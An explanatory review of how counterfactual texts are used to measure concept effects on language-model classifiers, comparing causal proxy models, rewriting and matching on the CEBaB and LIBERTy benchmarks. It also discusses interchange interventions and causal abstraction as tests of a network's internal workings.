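The GPT-3 rows come from a method that needs no training. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 six human edits that made the same kind of change, asked it to edit the new review in the same way, and ran N on the result. This did about as well as the proxies for three of the classifiers and better for the LSTM, where it was ahead on all three distances, even though each proxy had learned from 19,684 pairs. At least one of the six examples was imperfect, because a worker who was meant to make the service positive had only deleted the sentence "However, the server was not nice."

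GPT-3's error for BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.71 when the examples were matched reviews, four per prompt. The two reviews in each example describe different meals, so GPT-3 may have learned to write a different review instead of editing the original. The proxies were less affected, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their approach is more robust to poor counterfactuals. It was more robust by L2 and cosine, but GPT-3 with matched examples was still better than both proxies by NormDiff for BERT and RoBERTa.

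### Whether the pairing or the extra text brings the gain

S-Learner improves very little with the edited reviews, so Wu and colleagues infer that the proxies gain mainly from the counterfactual loss rather than from the additional text.

S-Learner provides only weak evidence for this. It reduces every review to four labels with three possible values each, so its regression has only 81 possible inputs. The original 1,755 reviews may well be enough to fit such a simple model, in which case extra text of any kind would have made little difference.

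The proxy trained without the interchange loss is better evidence. Each text in a pair served as both the original and the edit, so this version still learned N's outputs on the edited texts, but not which texts were edits of each other. Its error for BERT was 0.79. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing the interchange loss also removed all training in how to respond to a swap.

Another baseline shows that knowing which original each edit came from is not enough by itself. Wu and colleagues averaged the changes in N's output over all training pairs with the same concept and new value, and used that average as the estimate for every review. With human pairs, the error for BERT was 0.80, worse than S-Learner's. This baseline ignores both the review and the concept's old value. For the change "service to unknown", it averages the effects of removing complaints with the effects of removing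 compliments, and these largely cancel.

The proxies combine the link with the wording of the review and, on this evidence, need both. This supports a slightly narrower version of Wu and colleagues' conclusion.

### How good a score of 0.45 is

An L2 error of 0.45 is hard to judge without knowing how large the effects are, but an ablation allows a rough estimate of their size. Wu and colleagues used an exact copy of N, with no further training, as a hidden-state proxy. Its L2 error was 0.80 and its NormDiff 0.76 for BERT, and 0.84 and 0.83 for RoBERTa.

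L2 and NormDiff can be this close if the estimates point in the right direction or are tiny. The copies had poor cosine scores, 0.86 and 0.93, so their estimates must have been tiny. Both distances are then close to the length of the reference effect, which means the average effect on BERT's output has a length of about 0.8. An explainer that always reported no effect would therefore get an L2 error of about 0.80.

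By this measure, the earlier methods achieved very little. S-Learner's error of 0.74 is only slightly better than the 0.80 from reporting no effect. Abraham and colleagues were surprised to find that most published methods could not beat a simple baseline, which runs N on a matched review and takes the difference. That baseline's L2 error for BERT is 0.81. The proxies trained on human pairs remove a little under half of the 0.80 error, which is a real advance, but their typical error is still more than half as large as the typical effect.

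Part of that remainder is unavoidable. Two workers with the same review and the same goal will write different texts, and N's outputs for them may differ. Even an ideal explainer would have some error, because it has no information about which version the benchmark contains. Asking several workers for the same edit and running N on each version would give a rough estimate of this minimum error.

The cosine distance needs its own standard of comparison. The next table gives all three distances for BERT. INLP, an earlier method, repeatedly finds and deletes directions in N's internal values from which a linear classifier can predict the concept.

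| Explainer of BERT | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training review | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Matched review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner, no pairs | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Input-based proxy, matched pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input-based proxy, human pairs | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy, human pairs | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

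The explainer in the first row picks any training review, regardless of the requested change, runs N on it and subtracts N(x). Its cosine distance of 0.53 is still better than those of all three earlier methods in the table, including S-Learner's 0.63.

The subtraction probably explains this. Suppose N assigns all its probability to one star for x, three stars for the edited review, and five stars for the random review. The reference effect moves all the probability from one star to three, and the estimate moves it from one star to five. Both take the same amount away from one star, which is enough to lower the cosine distance to 0.5. S-Learner subtracts its own prediction for x instead of N(x), so it doesn't get this advantage.

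The proxies do subtract N(x), so their cosine distance of about 0.35 should be compared with a baseline of roughly 0.53. This is a smaller improvement than it would be over a baseline of 1. Abraham and colleagues used a different random explainer, the difference between two random lists of probabilities. Such a difference is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite direction, so its cosine distance averages 1.

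The ranking of explainers also depends on which distance metric is used. Matched reviews do better than S-Learner on cosine and NormDiff but worse on L2. It is safe to call one explainer better than another only when it does better on all three distances, as the proxies do against the earlier methods in this table.

### Training and testing on the same kind of edit

Training the input-based proxy on human-edited pairs instead of matched pairs lowers its L2 error for BERT from 0.63 to 0.45, even though there are only about a quarter as many human-edited pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the training counterfactuals. A human edit is surely closer to the true counterfactual than a matched review, which a different person wrote about a different meal.

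But the test pairs are also human edits, written for the same project under the same instructions. Part of the drop may therefore come from learning how CEBaB's workers tend to write, a bias that the training and test pairs share. The scores do not measure how much of the drop this explains.

The editors' habits would not affect matched pairs, so the improvement from 0.74 to 0.63 for the input-based proxy, or to 0.60 for the hidden-state proxy, is the clearer evidence that proxies learn something about N. This improvement is smaller than the other one for the input-based proxy (0.11 against 0.18), while the two are almost equal for the hidden-state proxy.

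### Generated counterfactuals and better matches

Gat and colleagues tested several ways to obtain x~ when explaining a prediction, and then ran N on it. They left out causal proxies because each proxy can explain only one model. They explained three fine-tuned classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) and two versions of Llama 2, a general language model that they prompted to rate the reviews.

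Their generators were ChatGPT, with or without three example edits, and T5, a much smaller language model trained on CEBaB's human edits. They also developed a new matching method. ChatGPT writes counterfactuals for the training reviews, some with the right concept changed and some with a wrong one. An encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, then learns to place each review near its correct counterfactuals and far from the incorrect ones. To explain a new review, the method picks the nearest existing review that has the requested value of the concept.

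The table gives the L2 error for BERT and the average error over all five networks and all three distances. Each method used either one counterfactual or the average of ten.

| Source of x~ | BERT, one | BERT, ten | Overall, one | Overall, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
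| Nearest review by the new encoder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matched on labels | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the requested value | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated counterfactuals clearly did better than matched existing reviews. The new encoder was the best matching method, and matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generation with a large language model. Matching seems to be limited by the shortage of suitable reviews. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the encoder's error for BERT fell from 0.70 to 0.14, so it usually picked the right text when there was one.

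T5 had the lowest error, although it is far smaller than ChatGPT. Gat and colleagues recommend training a small generator where human edits are available. T5 may also have benefited from training on edits by CEBaB's workers, who wrote the test edits too. ChatGPT without examples had no such training. If this helped T5, the gap of 0.05 between the two for BERT gives a rough idea of how much it lowered the error. That effect would be small compared with the gap between generated and matched texts, but T5 and ChatGPT differ in too many other ways for a firm estimate.

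Using ten counterfactuals instead of one helped every method, which Gat and colleagues list among their main findings. Among the methods in the table, it helped random reviews most, lowering their error for BERT by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for T5. Ten random reviews are no better as counterfactuals than one, but averaging them produces a more moderate prediction, which is less often badly wrong. Some of the better methods' gain presumably has the same cause. With matching, the error rises again beyond some number of matches because the extra ones are too dissimilar.

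For BERT, these figures of 0.42 to 0.47 look close to the proxies' 0.45, but the set-ups differ. Gat and colleagues trained their own classifiers. They also gave 24 changes equal weight in their average, whereas Wu and colleagues' formula averages over pairs, and CEBaB has more than twice as many for food as for noise. The safest comparison is still the one with GPT-3 in the proxy paper, where neither method had a clear lead.

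The errors were lower for Llama 2 than for BERT, for example 0.31 with T5 and the larger version. But the error of a random review was lower too, at 0.84 instead of 0.96, so Llama 2 is not necessarily easier to explain, and its ratings may just vary less from one review to another.

Gat and colleagues found similar patterns on a second benchmark they built, which covers the positions that texts take on topics such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4 wrote its reference counterfactuals. This makes a benchmark easy to build, but an explainer based on a related language model may share GPT-4's tendencies, just as a proxy may share those of the human editors.

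### Hidden concepts and newer networks

In all of these tests, the explainer receives all four concepts that CEBaB labels. Gao and Chen hid one or two of them and compared their linear explainer, MCCE, with the input-based proxy. The scores for BERT are averages over all choices of hidden concepts.

| Explainer of BERT | L2, one hidden | Cosine, one hidden | L2, two hidden | Cosine, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
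| Matched review | 1.52 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Input-based proxy | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.56 |

The L2 errors are on a different scale from those in the other papers, probably because they compare N's logits rather than its probabilities. For a matched review, N(x) cancels, so the error is the distance between N's outputs on two texts. The average error is 1.52, but two lists of probabilities can be at most 1.41 apart. Gao and Chen's linear model also approximates N's logits.

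In the table, hiding a second concept hurts S-Learner much more than it hurts the proxy. This makes sense because S-Learner needs the labels to separate one concept from another, whereas the human editors had kept the hidden concepts fixed for the proxy. The proxy's cosine distance rises from 0.56 to 0.60, about as much as it varies between choices of hidden concepts.

MCCE matches the proxy without any counterfactual pairs. Like the proxy and unlike S-Learner, it uses N's own representation of the text as well as the labels. Using that representation may account for more of the proxies' lead over S-Learner than Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests.

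Gao and Chen repeated the test with Llama 3, a more recent language model. With two concepts hidden, MCCE had the better cosine distance, 0.50 against 0.55, and the two methods were nearly equal on L2 distance, at 0.82 and 0.81. The cosine results with one hidden concept are less trustworthy because the three rival methods have exactly the same scores and standard deviations for Llama 3 as for RoBERTa, which looks like a copying error.

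Except for Llama 3, the networks with trained proxies in these comparisons are mostly outdated. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The results show how the methods compared on classifiers of that generation, but the ranking could change for a network that responds to reviews in more complicated ways.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses CEBaB as an ordinary set of labelled reviews to test models that first predict concepts and then predict the rating from them. It does not use the edits as counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues average the three distances into a single error and add a score for the order of the effects. They apply both measures to texts from a process they specified themselves, so the reference does not depend on what an editor chose to write.

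## What changes when the true counterfactuals are known

In the benchmark LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues compute each counterfactual from the process that generates the texts, instead of asking someone to write it. They released the benchmark as a preprint in January 2026 and published it that July.

### One applicant, two personal statements

One of LIBERTy's three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. The applicants' attributes are the concepts. Random draws set gender, race and age, and every other concept depends on earlier ones plus a random number, its noise:

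education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

status = 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

volunteering = 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise

certificates = 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise

Each result is rounded to a whole number within the concept's range. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and socioeconomic status from 0 (low) to 2 (high). The explained networks have to predict quality, which runs from 0 (not recommended) to 2 (recommended).

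GPT-4o then writes the statement from the applicant's attributes, a persona and a template. The persona supplies a skill, a family anecdote and a motive for the career. The template is an outline abstracted from a real personal statement. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token, and the same inputs should give the same text. With random sampling, changing one attribute often produced an entirely new story. Temperature zero makes the texts generic and repetitive, so Toker and colleagues use 990 personas and 1,235 templates to restore some variety. They mention that one could instead reuse the sampler's random numbers, as Ravfogel and colleagues do.

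Each counterfactual keeps the original's noise, persona and template but sets one concept to a new value. Whatever depends on that concept is recomputed, and GPT-4o writes the statement again from the new list of values. The noise doesn't have to be inferred, because it was recorded when the original was generated.

One published example is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high school education, nine years' experience in digital marketing and low socioeconomic status. The equations code her race and gender as 0 and her age group as 1. The next table is based on invented noise that fits her attributes and on the assumption that she has no certificates and does no volunteering. It shows how two changes carry through the equations, the published one from low to medium status and a second that gives her a master's degree.

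| Concept | Noise | Original | Status set to medium | Education set to master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.05 | 0.45 → 0 | 0 | 2 (set) |
| Status | 0.10 | 0.35 → 0 | 1 (set) | 1.25 → 1 |
| Experience | 0.20 | 0.70 → 1 | 0.70 → 1 | 1.30 → 1 |
| Volunteering | −0.30 | −0.30 → 0 | 0.00 → 0 | 0.40 → 0 |
| Certificates | 0.10 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.55 → 1 |
| Quality | 0.05 | 0.35 → 0 | 0.35 → 0 | 1.25 → 1 |

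Changing her status affects nothing else. Changing her education to a master's degree also changes her status to medium, adds a certificate, and moves her from "not recommended" to potential hire. An editor told to change only her education would have left out the certificate.

In the published pair, both statements open with the same sentence and tell the same anecdote about a family dinner. The original says that she has thrived "despite coming from a low socioeconomic background". The counterfactual attributes her strong work ethic to her "medium socioeconomic background". It also says that she has "embraced opportunities to lead teams", which is not in the original and which no equation requires.

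In an edited pair, the remark about leading teams would be an off-target change. In LIBERTy it is part of the true counterfactual, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts and writes this remark for a woman of medium status. The reference effect is exact for this process, but it includes GPT-4o's associations with status. If mentioning leadership raises N's score, the reference effect of status includes that increase.

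### Three datasets and eight methods

The other two datasets work the same way. One consists of interviews with nurses, from which a network predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work. Its causal graph comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In one published pair, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends on gender in that graph. The other consists of medical forum posts, from which a network predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease.

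The texts average more than 300 words. Each dataset has about 1,500 texts for training and testing the explained networks and 500 for training the explainers, none with counterfactuals. The test sets contain 1,317 pairs for the nurses, 932 for the diseases and 998 for the applicants.

Toker and colleagues explained five networks. They fine-tuned DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT), T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the data. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions. The eight explainers were:

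- rewriting by a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro
- three methods that match texts by overall similarity, using a general sentence encoder, an untuned DeBERTa, or a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the same label as the explained network
- two methods that match texts by predicted concepts, using either the most likely values or the full probabilities
- LEACE, which erases a concept from a network's internal values
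- ConceptShap, which divides the credit for a network's performance among concepts and gives only overall rankings

The error is the average of the three distances from CEBaB. Order-faithfulness compares the effects of two changes to the same text. The score is the share of classes for which the explainer and the reference agree on which change raises the probability more. Suppose a master's degree raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and a certificate raises it by 0.10. Estimates of 0.15 and 0.05 get this class right, while estimates of 0.15 and 0.20 get it wrong. Guessing would score about 0.5.

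| Explainer | Error, nurses | Error, diseases | Error, applicants | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching, most likely concepts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general encoder | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
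| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| LEACE | – | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals did far better than every matching method. Here they have a larger error than all five, and they rank the effects about as well as guessing would. Surprisingly, matching with a fine-tuned encoder does best here. When Gat and colleagues tested an encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings on CEBaB, its overall error was 0.66, the same as for choosing a random review with the requested value.

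The pattern is similar when the methods rank whole concepts by importance. Fine-tuned matching put between 78 and 88 per cent of concept pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset. Rewriting got 77 per cent right on the nurse dataset but 48 per cent on the disease dataset, and ConceptShap stayed below 50 per cent on every dataset.

### Whether imitation of editors explains the reversal

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the reference texts. People and language models both change a text as little as possible, so on CEBaB a model's rewrite resembles the human edit and scores well. Toker and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark measures how well models imitate human editing. In LIBERTy, the reference texts and the matched texts both come from a causal process that Gemini has no information about.

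Rewriting did worst in the disease data, with an error of 0.67. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Gemini fails because it misses the consequences of a change, since it should then fail most where a change has many consequences. Education affects four other concepts in the applicant data. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept, and the other two, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, affect only headache, so a minimal edit should come closest to the true counterfactual there.

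On the disease data, Llama and GPT-4o had the highest errors under rewriting, at 0.78 and 0.79, even though they were not fine-tuned on these texts. The three fine-tuned networks had errors between 0.54 and 0.63. This is evidence against unfamiliar wording as the cause of the errors, though Gemini may describe a strong fever differently from the GPT-4o texts used for fine-tuning.

For Llama on this dataset, rewriting scored 0.10 on order-faithfulness, far below guessing. Either the estimates put nearly everything in the wrong order, or many rewrites left Llama's output unchanged. An unchanged output gives an estimated difference of zero, which has no sign and so cannot match a positive or negative difference. The scores are not enough to tell which happened, but both possibilities suggest a more specific problem than a general ignorance of causes.

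Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, note that language models often struggle with counterfactual reasoning and propose breaking the task into parts to find out which factors limit them most. In LIBERTy, it would help to check separately whether Gemini changed the right concepts and whether it worded them as GPT-4o would have.

Much of the reversal depends on the disease data. On the other two datasets, rewriting does about as well as matching with the general encoder or the untuned DeBERTa. Methods that learned from the data still beat rewriting on average, so generated counterfactuals no longer have a clear lead on those datasets either.

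The two benchmarks also differ in the length of the texts, the rewriting model and the explained networks. The matching methods in LIBERTy average over three partners, but Toker and colleagues describe no averaging for rewrites. This difference in averaging probably matters little, because averaging ten rewrites improved ChatGPT's scores on CEBaB only slightly.

The imitation hypothesis is plausible, but these results do not establish it. To test it, researchers could have people edit LIBERTy's texts, then score each explainer against both the human edits and the structural counterfactuals. If rewriting outperformed the other explainers on the human edits but not on the structural counterfactuals, with the same texts and networks, the type of reference would explain the difference.

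### A matcher that resembles the network it explains

The winning matcher is a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the label, and so is one of the five explained networks. The table gives the errors for each explained network, averaged over the three datasets.

| Explainer | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
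| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The matcher's error is three times as large for GPT-4o as for DeBERTa. Fine-tuning the matcher lowers its error more for models that resemble it, which suggests that similarity matters, though GPT-4o could also be harder to explain. The error falls by 0.36 for DeBERTa, which has the same architecture and training task as the matcher. It falls by 0.21 for T5 and 0.17 for Qwen, which share only the task, and by 0.01 for Llama and 0.11 for GPT-4o, which share neither.

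Likeness therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the average score of 0.34. For the two networks without fine-tuning, the matcher still beats rewriting on average. But for GPT-4o on the applicant data, rewriting has the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for the fine-tuned matcher), although the matcher is better on order-faithfulness.

This matcher's success is odd for another reason. A network that learns to predict quality should place applicants of similar quality close together. The nearest applicant with a master's degree would then tend to be a weak one, about as good as the original applicant with a high school education, and the estimated effect of the degree would be too small. That could explain the poor result on CEBaB, where the nearest review with good service would tend to have the same rating as the original. Toker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning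 produces more meaningful neighbourhoods, but they do not explain why it helped here but not on CEBaB. An error of 0.16 is low enough to make an independent replication worthwhile.

### Which prompt worked best

Before the main experiments, Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for Gemini, using the applicant data and the three fine-tuned networks.

| Prompt | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
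|---|---|---|
| Only change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix all | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text of the January preprint describes "mediators and confounders" as the best technique, and the main experiments use it. With this technique, Gemini is told which concepts must stay fixed and which may change as a consequence. However, "fix all" scores better than "mediators and confounders" on both measures, and "fix confounders" also scores slightly better.

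The preprint describes "fix all" as telling Gemini to hold every other concept constant, but the prompt it prints lists all the concepts, says that some of them "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency", and leaves Gemini to decide which ones. The comparison therefore does not cleanly test holding everything else fixed. It does not show that Gemini does best under that condition, or that the most detailed causal instructions work best.

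The prompt hardly affects the main result. Switching to "fix all" would lower the error by 0.03, while the fine-tuned matcher averages 0.28 on the same three networks and data.

### What the pairs show about the networks

With true counterfactuals, researchers can also measure without an explainer how strongly N responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in N's probabilities to get a score between 0 and 2, then compare it with the concept's effect on the real label according to the equations.

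Changing an applicant's education shifts DeBERTa's prediction by 1.30 on average, close to the true effect of 1.36. GPT-4o's predictions shift less than the true effects for gender (0.21 against 0.37), race (0.42 against 0.64) and age (0.36 against 0.91). Toker and colleagues think post-training probably made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic concepts.

The scores only partly fit this account. GPT-4o also responds weakly to certificates (0.23 against 0.60) and volunteering (0.25 against 0.59), which are not demographic. For nurses, its response to race is 0.72, above the true effect of 0.48 and higher than any other tested network's. GPT-4o also never trained on LIBERTy's data, so nothing would have led it to match the equations.

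### The objection that the texts are synthetic

No real applicant or patient wrote these texts. Toker and colleagues reply that faithfulness is relative to the network being explained. If N scores one text higher than another, that difference is a fact about N, regardless of who wrote the texts or whether the causal graph describes the world correctly. They add that language models write a growing share of real text, so synthetic inputs are becoming normal.

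Thirteen graduates also rated 349 texts and 312 pairs. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave average scores of 4.85 for fluency, 4.79 for coherence, and 4.44 for how likely it was that the same person had written both texts of a pair in parallel worlds. They found 94 per cent of the specified concept values in the texts, but only 85 per cent in the applicants' statements. Some counterfactuals meant to change an applicant's education may therefore change a statement that barely mentions education.

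The reply successfully defends the reference effects but is weaker on whether the ranking of explainers would carry over to texts written by people. GPT-4o wrote every text in LIBERTy, so two matched statements probably have more in common than statements by two real applicants would. This favours matching, which had to pair reviews by different diners on CEBaB.

The instructions also required GPT-4o to mention every attribute explicitly. Few real applicants describe their socioeconomic background as "medium", and many don't state their race. A network that processes real applications may respond to a name, a school or a neighbourhood instead. An explainer that handles explicit statements well could still miss these indirect cues.

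### What this means for causal proxies

Toker and colleagues did not test causal proxy models. They chose methods that had performed well on CEBaB and had user-friendly code. Their rules would also have put a proxy at a disadvantage. The training texts have no counterfactuals, so a proxy would have had to learn from matched texts or a language model's rewrites.

The results are still a reason to be cautious about proxies that learn from human edits. For the applicant in the first table, such a proxy would learn the effect of a master's degree without the certificate that comes with it, and this omission would not show up in the proxy's score on other human edits.

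The size of this error is unknown because LIBERTy contains no human edits. Gemini's rewrites gave poor results, but people might not edit as badly. The results also do not apply directly to the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, whose causal graph has no arrows between concepts.

Training proxies on structural pairs would help settle the matter. Researchers can use the equations to produce as many pairs as they are willing to pay for GPT-4o to write. They could train four proxies for the same network from one set of original statements, one each on structural counterfactuals, human edits, rewrites by a language model and matched statements. They would then test all four against structural counterfactuals of new statements.

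In the structural training pairs, x~ is x*, so the pair error is zero. If the proxy trained on these pairs did much better than the one trained on human edits, the likely reason would be errors in the edits. If both did badly, the problem would be in the proxies or their training. Testing both proxies on human edits as well would show how much of a proxy's score on those edits comes from sharing the editors' habits.

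Even perfect pairs would not make every estimate exact, because the proxy does not receive the noise. In the worked example, the master's degree leads to a certificate only because the noise for certificates is above 0.05. Among applicants with the same attributes whose experience stays at the same level, about 36 per cent would gain a certificate. The original statement may not indicate whether an applicant is one of them, so the best a proxy can do is predict the average over both groups. The same limit applies to every explainer that receives only the text, so zero error is not a realistic target on LIBERTy.

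No published study appears to have trained a causal proxy on structural pairs. The closest later work, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), generates chains of counterfactuals, rejects the unfaithful ones, and uses the rest to build a causal graph of the concepts through which a language model reaches its prediction. The graph describes how the model connects the concepts, which may differ from how they are connected in the world.

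## Whether the proxy shows how the network works inside

A proxy could predict every change in N's output correctly and still use different steps from the ones N uses.

### Two networks that give the same ratings

Suppose a review contains only an opinion of the food and an opinion of the service, each either good (1) or bad (0). P has one hidden unit for the food and one for the service, and it adds them up:

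rating = 1 + 2 × food + service

N has four hidden units, a to d, one for each combination of opinions. For any review, one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. N's output is a + 2b + 3c + 4d, which amounts to looking up the rating in a table.

| Food | Service | P's food and service units | N's active unit | Rating from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0, 0 | a | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0, 1 | b | 2 |
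| Good | Bad | 1, 0 | c | 3 |
| Good | Good | 1, 1 | d | 4 |

No other reviews are possible, so the table includes every counterfactual. Better service adds one star in both networks, and comparing their ratings will never reveal a difference.

Interchange interventions, which copy internal values from one run into another, reveal a difference between the proxy P and the network N. Suppose we copy values from a review with bad food and good service into a review with good food and bad service. If we copy P's service unit, P outputs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the correct rating for good food and good service. In N, units a and d are 0 in both runs, so only b and c matter. Copying b alone gives 5, copying c alone gives 0, copying both gives 2, and copying neither leaves the rating at 3. No choice of units gives 4. So although P explains N's ratings perfectly, it would be wrong to infer from P that N has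 a service unit.

### Swapping the same units in an untrained copy

Wu and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on real networks. Their hidden-state proxy reserves a block of units for each concept. They made an exact copy of N and, without training it further, swapped the same blocks in it to estimate each concept's effect. The table compares the copy's errors with those of the proxy trained on human-edited pairs.

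| Network | L2, untrained copy | L2, trained proxy | Cosine, untrained copy | Cosine, trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

For BERT, the copy's estimated effects were close to zero, so replacing N's values in the block reserved for service hardly changed N's rating. After training, the same replacement changes P's rating in about the right way, while P's score on the ordinary rating task fell only from 0.70 to 0.69. The two networks have the same architecture and rate reviews about equally well, but they respond very differently to the replacement because training created the well-defined location for service in P.

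The copy of GPT-2 failed less badly, probably because its blocks lie directly below the final classifier. Any quarter of the vector there carries some information about the rating, so swapping it has some effect. But the direction of that effect was no more accurate than when Wu and colleagues used a random training review as the counterfactual, which gave a cosine distance of 0.56.

This experiment shows that N does not represent the service in the units that P uses for it. The blocks are consecutive slices of a vector, and nothing in N's original training would have put the service in one slice and the food in the next. N may still represent the service in another layer, at another position in the text, or as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. The four-unit network has such a direction, because b + d equals 1 exactly when the service is good.

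### A test on N itself

Evidence about N's internal steps has to come from interventions on N. Causal abstraction, the relation that interchange training is meant to build into a network, can also be tested in a network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers specify which of the network's internal values correspond to the variables of a simpler causal model, such as a short algorithm, then swap values in both and compare the effects.

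A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores the result in a particular hidden unit. Another is that the unit stores the sum of the last two. Both hypotheses predict the same ordinary sums. To tell them apart, we can run the network on 1, 3, 5 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the unit's value from the second run into the first. If the unit stores the sum of the first two numbers, this replaces 4 with 9, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. If it stores the sum of the last two, this replaces 8 with 11, and the output should be 1 + 11 = 12.

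The mapping is essential to the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the formal theory, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. A diagram of P's service units would be such a story if it were presented as a diagram of N.

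The simplest mappings assign each variable its own set of units, which is often too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. An earlier search found no sets of units that held these answers, but the answers appeared once the researchers rotated the layer's values, that is, described the same values along new axes.

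Applied to restaurant reviews, the test would keep N's weights fixed and search for a service direction, in a procedure called distributed alignment search:

1. Run N on the original review and on a source review with good service, and record the values in one layer.
2. Rotate both lists of values, and copy the first few entries of the source's list into the original's.
3. Rotate the result back and let N finish its computation.
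4. Compare the output with N(x~), N's output on an edited version of the review, and adjust the rotation to reduce the gap.

This search reverses the training of the hidden-state proxy, because it leaves the weights unchanged and looks for where the network already represents service. The result needs checking on new pairs, usually by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts. Wu and colleagues did not run such a search on their classifiers, so their results don't show whether N represents service separately from food, or where.

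The search would inherit the pair error, since its targets are outputs on edited reviews. It also has a weakness of its own.

### Mappings that fit too easily

The more freedom the mapping has, the less a good fit proves. The table-lookup network passes the test for addition if we allow a linear map, one that uses only weighted sums. Describe its four units by four new numbers:

- service = b + d
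- food = c + d
- both = d
- total = a + b + c + d

We can recover the original units from these numbers, so no information is lost. For good food and bad service, the new numbers are 0, 1, 0 and 1. If we copy in "service = 1" and convert back, we get a = −1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0, and N outputs −1 + 2 + 3 = 4, the result that addition gives. Every such swap gives the right answer, because a + 2b + 3c + 4d always equals total + service + 2 × food. But no review produces a value of −1 or activates two entries of the table at once.

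In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result. If the mapping may be any reversible function, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer has a setting that produces each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from the preserved input and then set the hidden values to produce the required output, so the network appears to implement an algorithm that the mapping is computing.

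Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. They repeated the task with two pairs of objects, using mappings that were themselves neural networks. With linear mappings, the fit got worse in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the intermediate answers are no longer there. With the more powerful neural network mappings, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the best mapping achieved over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy.

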